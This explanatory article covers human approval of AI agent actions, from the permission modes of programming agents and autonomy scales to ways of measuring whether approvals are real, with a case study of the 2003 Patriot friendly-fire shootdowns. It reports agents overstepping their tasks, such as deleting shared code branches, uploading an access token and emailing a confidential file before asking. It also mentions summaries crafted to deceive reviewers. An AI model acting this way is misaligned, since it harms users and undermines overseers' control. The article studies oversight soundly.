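# When human approval of AI agent actions is only nominal: workload, familiarity, training and the competence of approvers

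## Background: people who approve a machine's actions

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking some of these actions, and do not take them without it. Permission for one proposed action is called an approval, and the person asked for it is the approver. The approver may be an ordinary user or someone an organisation has appointed to the role.

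Companies and governments rely on approval to keep AI agents under human control, but this works only if the person really decides. An approver who says yes to everything leaves the decision with the machine. Crews of automated air defence systems have faced this problem since the 1980s.

### What an AI agent is

Experts have not settled on one definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a language model, which reads the user's instructions and plans a series of steps. The model carries out those steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that can, for instance, write to a file, query a database or make a payment.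 With the right tools, an agent can do direct damage, such as deleting a database, where a chatbot without tools could only give bad advice.

What an agent can do is separate from how freely it does it. IMDA calls the first the agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and their permissions. For example, an agent with read-only access to a customer database cannot alter a record. The second is autonomy, which depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people take part in the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision. A simple agent that runs unattended has more autonomy than a highly capable one that must consult its user before every action. Approval is therefore a setting, and in many products the user can change it with a keystroke.

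### One approval request from start to finish

One example, described by IMDA, is CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Suppose a developer asks the agent to back up a database before a change. The agent first reads the project's files, which needs no approval because reading alters nothing. It then writes a shell command, a line of text for the computer's operating system to execute. The command copies the entire database, compresses the copy and saves it in a backup folder under the day's date.

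Before the command runs, the software around the model checks it against the permission rules, finds that shell commands need approval, and pauses. The developer sees a prompt with the command and a plain-language explanation that the agent will create a full compressed backup, the system will ask for the database password, and the original data will stay unchanged. If the developer says yes, the command runs and its output goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. If the developer says no, nothing happens to the database and the agent has to find another way. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, can also attach a note to either answer, so they can correct the agent when they refuse.

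The exchange may take two seconds, but a careful approver has a fair amount to check. CodeBuddy supplies both the command and the explanation, so the explanation might not match the command. The backup folder will now hold a complete copy of the data, and other people may have access to that folder. The prompt doesn't show who has access, so the developer has to know already or check.

### Other settings a user can choose

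Few people answer a prompt for every action, because agent products offer many ways to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's six permission modes, which differ in what runs without a prompt and therefore in when the person decides.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | When the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Before most edits, commands and network requests |
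| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands in the working folder | Before other commands; reviews edits afterwards |
| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that pass an automated check | When the agent presents its plan |
| Auto | Everything that passes an automated check | Seldom, mostly when the check keeps blocking the agent |
| Don't ask | Tools on a list of allowed ones | In advance, when writing the list |
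| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Once, when switching the prompts off |

A person who approves a plan also chooses how closely to watch the agent carry it out. In Claude Code, they can approve the plan and let the agent proceed in auto mode, approve it but keep a prompt for each edit, or reject it and send the agent back to planning. If they choose auto mode, they approve actions they have seen only in outline.

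Users can allow a class of commands in advance by saving a rule. Many prompts include an option such as "yes, don't ask again", which stops that kind of prompt from appearing in future. How long the permission lasts varies. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires with the session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for that command or project. The breadth of the rule matters more than its duration. A rule that lets the agent run a code formatter permits one harmless action, but a rule that lets it run any Python program permits nearly anything a computer can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that many users set up such blanket rules for convenience.

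OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, combines approval with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can access on the computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the approval policy controls when the agent must stop and request approval. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and requests approval only to go beyond it. Under "never", it does not request approval at all.

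The newest option is to have a second AI model approve the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous or outside what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex, which answers requests to cross the sandbox boundary in the user's place. Until recently, a person approved actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away when every file change and shell command prompted them for approval. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that most other Claude apps were to follow at the end of October.

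People still approve some actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Organisations can write rules that force a prompt for particular actions in any mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People see fewer prompts than before, and a larger share of them concern actions that a person or software has flagged as risky.

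### From manual control to full autonomy

Engineers described such arrangements long before language models existed. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of equipment under water. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, includes a later version by Sheridan. At level 1 the operator does everything without the computer's help. At level 2 the computer offers a set of possible actions, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and tells the operator afterwards, with less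 obligation to do so at each level. At level 10 it ignores the operator.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for approval, because from level 6 the machine acts if the human does nothing. Patriot, a mobile ground-based missile system that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles, has one mode on each side of that step. In semi-automatic mode, its computer classifies the objects on the radar, queries them electronically to find out whether they are friendly, and recommends what to do. In automatic mode, the computer handles the whole process. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir and analysis by an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, Patriot will not fire in semi-automatic mode unless the operator authorises it, but will fire in automatic mode unless the operator halts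 it. Specialists often call the first arrangement "in-the-loop" control and the second "on-the-loop" control.

The automatic mode exists because defence against a ballistic missile is too complex and fast for a person to take part in each step. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Army no longer uses the mode because of friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), though the system can still run in it.

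The same two terms apply to AI agents, though the name of Claude Code's "Manual" mode is misleading. The mode is semi-automatic in the Patriot sense, because the agent devises and executes the action and the person only authorises it. Under manual control, the person would type the command. Bypass mode is automatic, since the agent carries on unless the user interrupts. Auto mode is also automatic, but a second machine does most of the halting.

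Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents places the approver higher than Sheridan's does. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver is one step below full autonomy, while Sheridan's level 5 is in the middle of his range. The scales differ because Sheridan's levels describe who makes a given decision, while Feng and colleagues' describe how much of the whole task the user shares in. Their approver has no part in the planning and hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action. IMDA adapted this scale to four levels, and at the lowest a person reviews and approves every action. The word "approver" thus covers both someone who follows each step of the work and someone who sees a handful of steps out of hundreds and so has far less information to judge by.

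### The approver as a supervisor

A person in either position no longer operates the machine directly. Their work is now supervisory control, which means setting goals for the machine, watching it and intervening. Hawley and colleagues trace the idea to Sheridan's interest in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so controllers cannot steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between the people on Earth and the computers on board.

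He also listed the person's remaining tasks under such an arrangement: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the experience. A developer using a programming agent does all of this. Answering an approval prompt is a small part of the work, an intervention whose timing is set by the machine. The quality of the answer depends on the other tasks, because someone who set the goal and followed the work can see at once how a proposed command fits in, while someone who has been doing other things must judge it without that context.

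Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person approving an AI agent's actions is usually also its user. This complicates approval because the person who is supposed to hold up the task if necessary is also the one who most wants it finished.

Research on supervisory control supplies two of the terms for what can go wrong, and the makers of AI agents have popularised a third.

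Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it against other information. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), links it to people's over-trust in systems that have performed reliably in the past.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. For the developer with the database, it would include knowing that the backup exists, that the agent's next command will change the original, and what will break if the backup is faulty.

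Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, to the point where the approver stops reading the prompts. It differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it and can affect even an approver who reads every word.

### Why organisations require approval

The most obvious purpose of approval is to prevent harm. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overreached. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a program, from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. In each case the agent went further than the user intended while carrying out the task. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot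 test for every such case beforehand because they build agents to find their own sequence of steps. IMDA advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as making a payment, sending a message or permanently deleting data, and also for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. A person can correct a bad edit later but may not be able to reverse a payment.

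Approval also lets users consent to how an agent does a task, since asking for a result does not mean agreeing to every way of reaching it. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the closest match by name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. An approval prompt that names the job lets the user confirm whether it is the right one. People also differ in what they are happy to delegate, so IMDA suggests that users might set their own limits, such as a price above which the agent must ask before it buys.

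The remaining purpose of approval is to establish who is responsible. IMDA insists that humans stay accountable for what agents do, and says that actions that may trigger legal liability need a person's approval. It suggests that approvers justify their answers in writing when the action is high-risk. Mitchell and colleagues name legal compliance as one aim of human oversight and point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Records matter as much as the decision for this purpose. OpenAI, describing how it runs Codex internally, lists the questions of when human approval is necessary and what data exist to explain an agent's behaviour afterwards.

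A single approval does not necessarily serve all of these purposes. If an engineer approves a deletion without reading the prompt, the organisation can still see from the log whom to ask about it. But the approval did nothing to protect the data, and it is hard to call it consent.

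## What separates a real approval from a nominal one

Like the engineer who does not read the prompt, a missile crew can approve an action without deciding anything. Hawley concluded from his years with the Patriot missile system that when a crew lacks adequate training, its automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system", in which the machine determines what happens even if the crew sits at the console and presses the buttons.

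When Hawley wrote this in 2017, US rules had for roughly twenty years required such systems to stay under "positive human control". He said nobody ever clearly defined the phrase, and it had little influence on how the Army built or used its missile systems. Officials, developers and users were confident that they met the requirement, even if that meant little more than a "warm body" at the control station. The problem extends beyond missiles. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. He concluded that people generally could not do what the policies asked.

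Hawley's team had tried to supply the missing definitions a decade earlier. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines meaningful human oversight as supervision that is "actual and not theoretical or abstract". Positive human control is the part of this that concerns the firing decision. It means that the decision to shoot or not to shoot comes from conscious problem solving and discernment, and not merely from automation bias, which the paper describes as "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendation.

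These definitions capture the right idea, but they describe an operator's thinking, and an operator presses the same button whether they have thought hard or not at all. Training records cannot establish whether an approval is real either, since Hawley admitted in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. An inspector can, however, observe whether an operator's answers vary with the proposals.

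### Measuring the difference

An approval is nominal if the approver would have given it whether or not the action was bad. Nobody can check this for a single approval, because the approver saw only one version of the proposal. Over many decisions, the measure is the catch rate (the share of bad actions that the approver stops) minus the false rejection rate (the share of acceptable actions that the approver stops).

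One way to measure approval is to take the percentage of bad actions an approver rejects and subtract the percentage of good actions they reject. If the result is zero, the approver is as likely to reject a good action as a bad one. An approver who stops every bad action and no good ones gets 100 percentage points. Most approvers fall in between, so approval can be more or less nominal. The subtraction is necessary because someone who rejected everything would also catch every bad action. Statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to judge medical tests.

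Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. Two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each go through all 1,000 and reject 30.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals rejected (of 20) | 18 (90%) | 1 (5%) |
| Good proposals rejected (of 980) | 12 (1.2%) | 29 (3.0%) |
| Proposals approved (of 1,000) | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Harmful proposals approved | 2 | 19 |
| Catch rate minus false rejection rate | 88.8 points | 2.0 points |

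A manager who sees only the approval rate cannot tell Anna from Ben, though Ben lets through 19 harmful actions and Anna two. Ben does little better than chance, since rejecting 30 proposals at random would stop at least one harmful action 46% of the time. The approval rate doesn't show the difference between them because harmful proposals are rare. When 2% of proposals are harmful, an approver's decisions on them can change the rate by at most two percentage points, so the rate mainly reflects how the approver treats good proposals.

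The comparison of two rates comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong. The theory measures separately how well a person can tell good from bad and how readily they object. An approver who becomes more suspicious but no better at telling good actions from bad will stop more of both.

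It is better to report both the catch rate and the false rejection rate than only the difference between them. Subtracting one from the other gives a percentage point of each the same weight, even though the consequences of a missed bad action and a false rejection can differ greatly. An organisation might accept many false rejections to gain a little on the catch rate when the action is wiping a live database, but it would not when the action is reformatting a file.

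*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that provides figures for part of this measure. Participants answered permission prompts from an agent that sometimes tried to do more than it should. In the group with a human in the loop, they approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that appeared in prompts, a catch rate of about 60%. False rejections were probably few, because the agent still completed most of the actions that the task required. The participants' approvals were far from nominal, although they missed many overreaching actions.

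The experimenters knew which actions were overreaching because they had planted them. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of bad actions to check approvals against. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes two ways to get one. An organisation can insert known bad outputs among those awaiting approval. It can also have people with ample time and resources judge a sample of past cases, then compare their verdicts with what approvers caught under a normal workload.

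An average can mislead if an approver treats some kinds of proposal more carefully than others. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a recruitment report from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a hiring manager whose software scores applicants red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, however carefully they assessed the green applicants. A developer may likewise read every request to delete something but approve every request to use the network without reading it. An organisation would notice this only if it calculated the rates separately for each kind of action.

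### What an approver needs

A low score shows that approval is nominal but not why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, someone who approves individual actions needs to see and understand the relevant facts, have time to consider them, have the authority to refuse, and receive the request before the action becomes irreversible.

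Many approval prompts leave out the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and file systems, found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A harmless script and one that deletes a folder can produce the same prompt. An approver who sees only that prompt could approve one and reject the other only by luck, so the measure for such prompts is zero however careful the approver is.

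Approvers cannot judge an action from information they cannot interpret. Some agents propose long one-line commands that contain everything an expert would need, but a user who cannot read them can hardly tell a backup from a deletion. Professionals can have the same problem. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an example in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, but judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and in some instances followed them uncritically.

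Approvers need enough time to check what they are approving. A developer whose agent proposes to back up a database might need several minutes to find out who can read the backup folder. With ten seconds, they can judge only whether the command looks familiar, and a command that exposes the data looks as familiar as one that does not. Sterz and colleagues add that extreme time pressure can prevent people from acting as well as from thinking, for example when the option to override appears for only a split second.

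An approver without authority to refuse may recognize a bad proposal but be unable to stop it. The EDPS gives the example of Poland's employment services, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Software can also make a refusal ineffective. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes reviews that record a rejection but still let the agent carry out the action, so the click "records assent but does not control execution". An approval is also ineffective if the agent can change the action afterwards without asking again.

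The request must also come while a refusal can still make a difference. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that an approval prompt can appear after the meaningful decision has already happened. An agent might email a confidential file to a customer and then request permission to log the message as sent. Refusing would stop only the log entry. The point of no return may also come later than it seems. Patriot operators, for example, can still abort a missile in flight for a short time after launch.

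Even when all these conditions hold, the approver must also want to stop bad actions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly. Users who approve their own agents' actions have a milder conflict of interest, since they want the work finished.

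An organisation can check most of these conditions by inspecting its prompts, schedules and rules, which is less work than testing people. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that such checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while empirical tests take a lot of resources. Checking the conditions helps to explain a poor catch rate and to rule out arrangements that cannot work, but it does not prove that a particular approver catches anything.

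### Hard cases

Suppose a skilled reviewer supervises an agent that never makes a mistake. She approves everything and has no errors to catch, so she has no catch rate and her record looks just like that of a colleague who never reads a prompt. Her approvals are real because she would have refused a bad action. A supervisor can check this with a seeded test, which places a known bad proposal among the real ones and blocks it from taking effect. Her approvals may still be a waste of time, since they add no safety when there are no errors to correct.

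A reviewer who rejects three proposals in ten at random also gives only nominal approvals. His catch rate and false rejection rate are both 30%, so the measure is zero. He still looks strict, and his employer might point to his many refusals as proof of human control. Real reviewers might also reject proposals for reasons unrelated to their merits. Sterz and colleagues note that badly designed oversight jobs can lead people to override a system's outputs just so that they feel needed. A quota for rejections could have a similar effect, since the easiest way to meet it is to refuse a few proposals without reading them.

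Some users knowingly switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted 80 reports involving users who had let the agent do everything without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. These users don't approve individual actions, even nominally. They make one decision, to let the agent act alone, and that decision is real if they understood what they were permitting. The agent's actions get no more scrutiny than they would from someone who clicks yes every time, but nobody mistakes this arrangement for human review.

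The most difficult case is a reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary of what it plans to do. She can reject bad proposals when the summaries are accurate. But if the agent misunderstands its own action and describes it as harmless, she will have good reason to approve it. Her approval is therefore only nominal for errors that the summaries don't reveal. A seeded test can miss this if the planted proposals come with accurate summaries, because she can score well on those.

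*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to deceive reviewers with benign-looking summaries. If harmful actions come with more persuasive summaries than harmless ones, a reviewer could reject a larger share of the harmless actions than of the harmful ones, which would make the measure negative.

A clear explanation can lead people to worse decisions. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for hypothetical patients, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A reviewer needs some evidence that does not come from the agent, such as the file the agent will change or a list of who can read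 that file. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that, once a task is finished, an agent's persuasive account is weaker evidence than a check of the result.

### Automation bias and legal responsibility

Automation bias is one cause of nominal approval. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. But a Polish adviser whose manager forbade overrides could distrust the algorithm completely and still let its results stand. The 2006 definition of positive human control is too narrow because it includes automation bias as the only alternative to a conscious decision.

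Automation bias affects a person's judgement, but it does not always make their approval entirely nominal, because approval is nominal when the person's answer makes no difference. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. This means they missed more errors, but not necessarily all of them.

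Legal responsibility is a separate matter, because a signature can make someone answerable for a decision they had no real chance to make. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it. After one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer who had not halted the engagement. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

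Sterz and colleagues would say that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. They caution against treating this as a legal standard, since legal definitions of responsibility vary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for human control. The system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons (tracking), and it must lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it (tracing). A log of nominal approvals does not meet the tracing condition, because the approver it names either did not understand the behaviour or could not influence it.

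Under UK data protection law, a decision is "solely automated" if it involves no meaningful human involvement, even if a person clicked to approve it. The ICO's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The hiring manager's red rejections fail this test, so the employer must give those applicants the safeguards that the law attaches to automated decisions. The rule covers only decisions about people that have legal or similarly significant effects (ICO, *What is ADM?*, 2026), which leaves out most of what a programming agent does.

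### When the stated level of autonomy is wrong

An organisation can let an agent act without approval openly, or by accident while its documents still describe a person in control. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system in the second situation should no longer be labelled as under human control. It proposes a scale on which banks and other financial firms would state how autonomous each agent is, in a form that others can test.

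The scale runs from T0, where the system can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time. At T2, the agent carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves each material action after seeing exactly what it will affect. For example, a loan agent checks an applicant's credit and income but pauses before writing anything to the bank's systems. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and turns to a person only when it is uncertain or meets a predefined hazard, as when a trading-surveillance agent closes minor alerts itself and passes on unfamiliar ones.

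Hsu and colleagues hold that an approval step in the software is not enough to make an agent T2; evidence such as approval logs and seeded tests must also show that people really consider what they approve. If the approvals are merely a formality, the agent is more autonomous than stated, and Hsu and colleagues would classify it as T3. An assessor can therefore test Hawley's remark about de facto automation on a particular system and could show it to be false there.

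Even the T3 label may overstate the protection. A T3 agent is supposed to recognise when it needs help, so a request from it signals something unusual. An agent built for T2 pauses at every material action, whether or not anything is wrong, so its requests don't indicate a problem. If people approve them all by reflex, the system has neither the protection of T2 nor that of T3.

A system with only nominal approval also lacks the protections of T4, where software blocks any action outside set limits and the system falls back to a safe state if it cannot continue. A card-fraud system that approves or declines payments within milliseconds is an example of T4. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. Nominal approval is therefore risky partly because an organisation that relies on it may think it does not need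 the safeguards it would have built for an openly autonomous agent.

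## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot crews were formally in control of a highly automated system when the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries had shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The amount of human control varied. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire. In the F/A-18 case, an officer gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile. The Patriot crew in the F-16 incident had apparently left their posts.

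### What the crews were facing

Patriot units were used in the war to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assignment to shoot down aircraft, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile, so nearly everything in the air was friendly.

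A tactical control officer, who had the authority to fire, and an assistant ran each battery's engagements from a van. Several batteries answered to a battalion command post, where a tactical director coordinated them.

Some crews knew before the war that the system made mistakes. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, recounts one from his time as a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers in the command post were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the radar showed missiles where there was nothing. A battery in Jordan had had the same problem, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training system could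 not reproduce the false missiles, so crews could not practise on them.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 am, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry.

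The system then tried to identify the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado did not reply, and the Patriot crew launched a missile that killed both airmen.

The Patriot crew did not know that the missing IFF reply was weak evidence of a hostile aircraft. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado was the second of a pair, and according to an analysis on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional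 development site, the other aircraft had working IFF.

Accounts of how long the crew had to decide vary widely. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which would include the missile's flight. The Ministry of Defence's figure deserves the most weight because its board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

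The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

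### The F-16, 24 March

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-homing missile and damaged the radar, AP reported. Nobody was hurt, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to AFP's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the Patriot's lock on the F-16 as preparation for firing. The crew had reportedly left the system on automatic while they took cover, and the system had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*). If so, nobody was there to halt a launch, whatever the display showed and however much time there was. The only person who made a decision was the pilot, who mistook the battery for an enemy missile site, according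 to the Defense Science Board.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to take what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and select targets, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad flew near Karbala, where US forces expected Iraqi missiles with chemical warheads. According to CNA (2018), a US military research organisation, an airborne early-warning aircraft was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the friendly ones. Its computer then reclassified one of the jets as a ballistic missile that would land in the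 area the battalion was defending.

One battery reported a missile to the command post, which also designated the object a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected it and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which draws on Central Command's summary of its investigation, reports that these matching detections made the operators "increasingly confident". Riggs adds, from unnamed Army sources, that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the forward battery, Echo. The symbol did not resemble any false missile the soldiers had seen.

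The agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. A second radar could therefore repeat the error or help cause it. The early-warning aircraft offered an independent check, but its report was not attached to the object on the Patriot display.

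With seconds left before the predicted impact, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The Patriot missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. The display showed that the target had been hit, but Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had shot down an aircraft.

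Standby did, in a sense, add the intended approval step, since the missile could not launch until a person acted. But the action that readied the launcher also removed the last barrier to firing, so nobody had to decide whether to fire at this particular object, and the tactical director approved the shot without knowing it. A user of an AI agent would be in the same position if a button marked "resume" also approved every command waiting in the queue.

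According to Riggs, the operators could have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles had been launched before anyone did. CNA counts this omission among several errors of human judgement. The operator who gave the order to fire had not examined the track first or been following the information that identified the jets as friendly.

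The Washington Post article instead describes the order as an instruction to launch two missiles, which would make it an ordinary mistaken approval. CNA, Riggs and Hawley all describe an order to make the launchers ready, followed by an automatic launch, so their version is more likely. Some uncertainty will remain because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

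He also tells of two crews who held their fire. About 100 miles further south, Alpha battery's display had started showing the other F/A-18 as a missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo's and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, Echo's display showed fifteen missiles at once, which were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

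### What the 18% figure means

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives the rate of fratricide (attacks on one's own side) as 18%, or two of 11. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident, even though the Patriot did not fire.

The 18% is the share of engagements that were mistakes. It does not measure how often crews accepted a false alarm, because it leaves out the false alarms they did not fire on. Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. If 100 of them had met the conditions for firing and crews had fired on two, they would have caught 98% of the false alarms. If only four had met the conditions and crews had still fired on two, they would have caught 50%, and the 18% would be unchanged.

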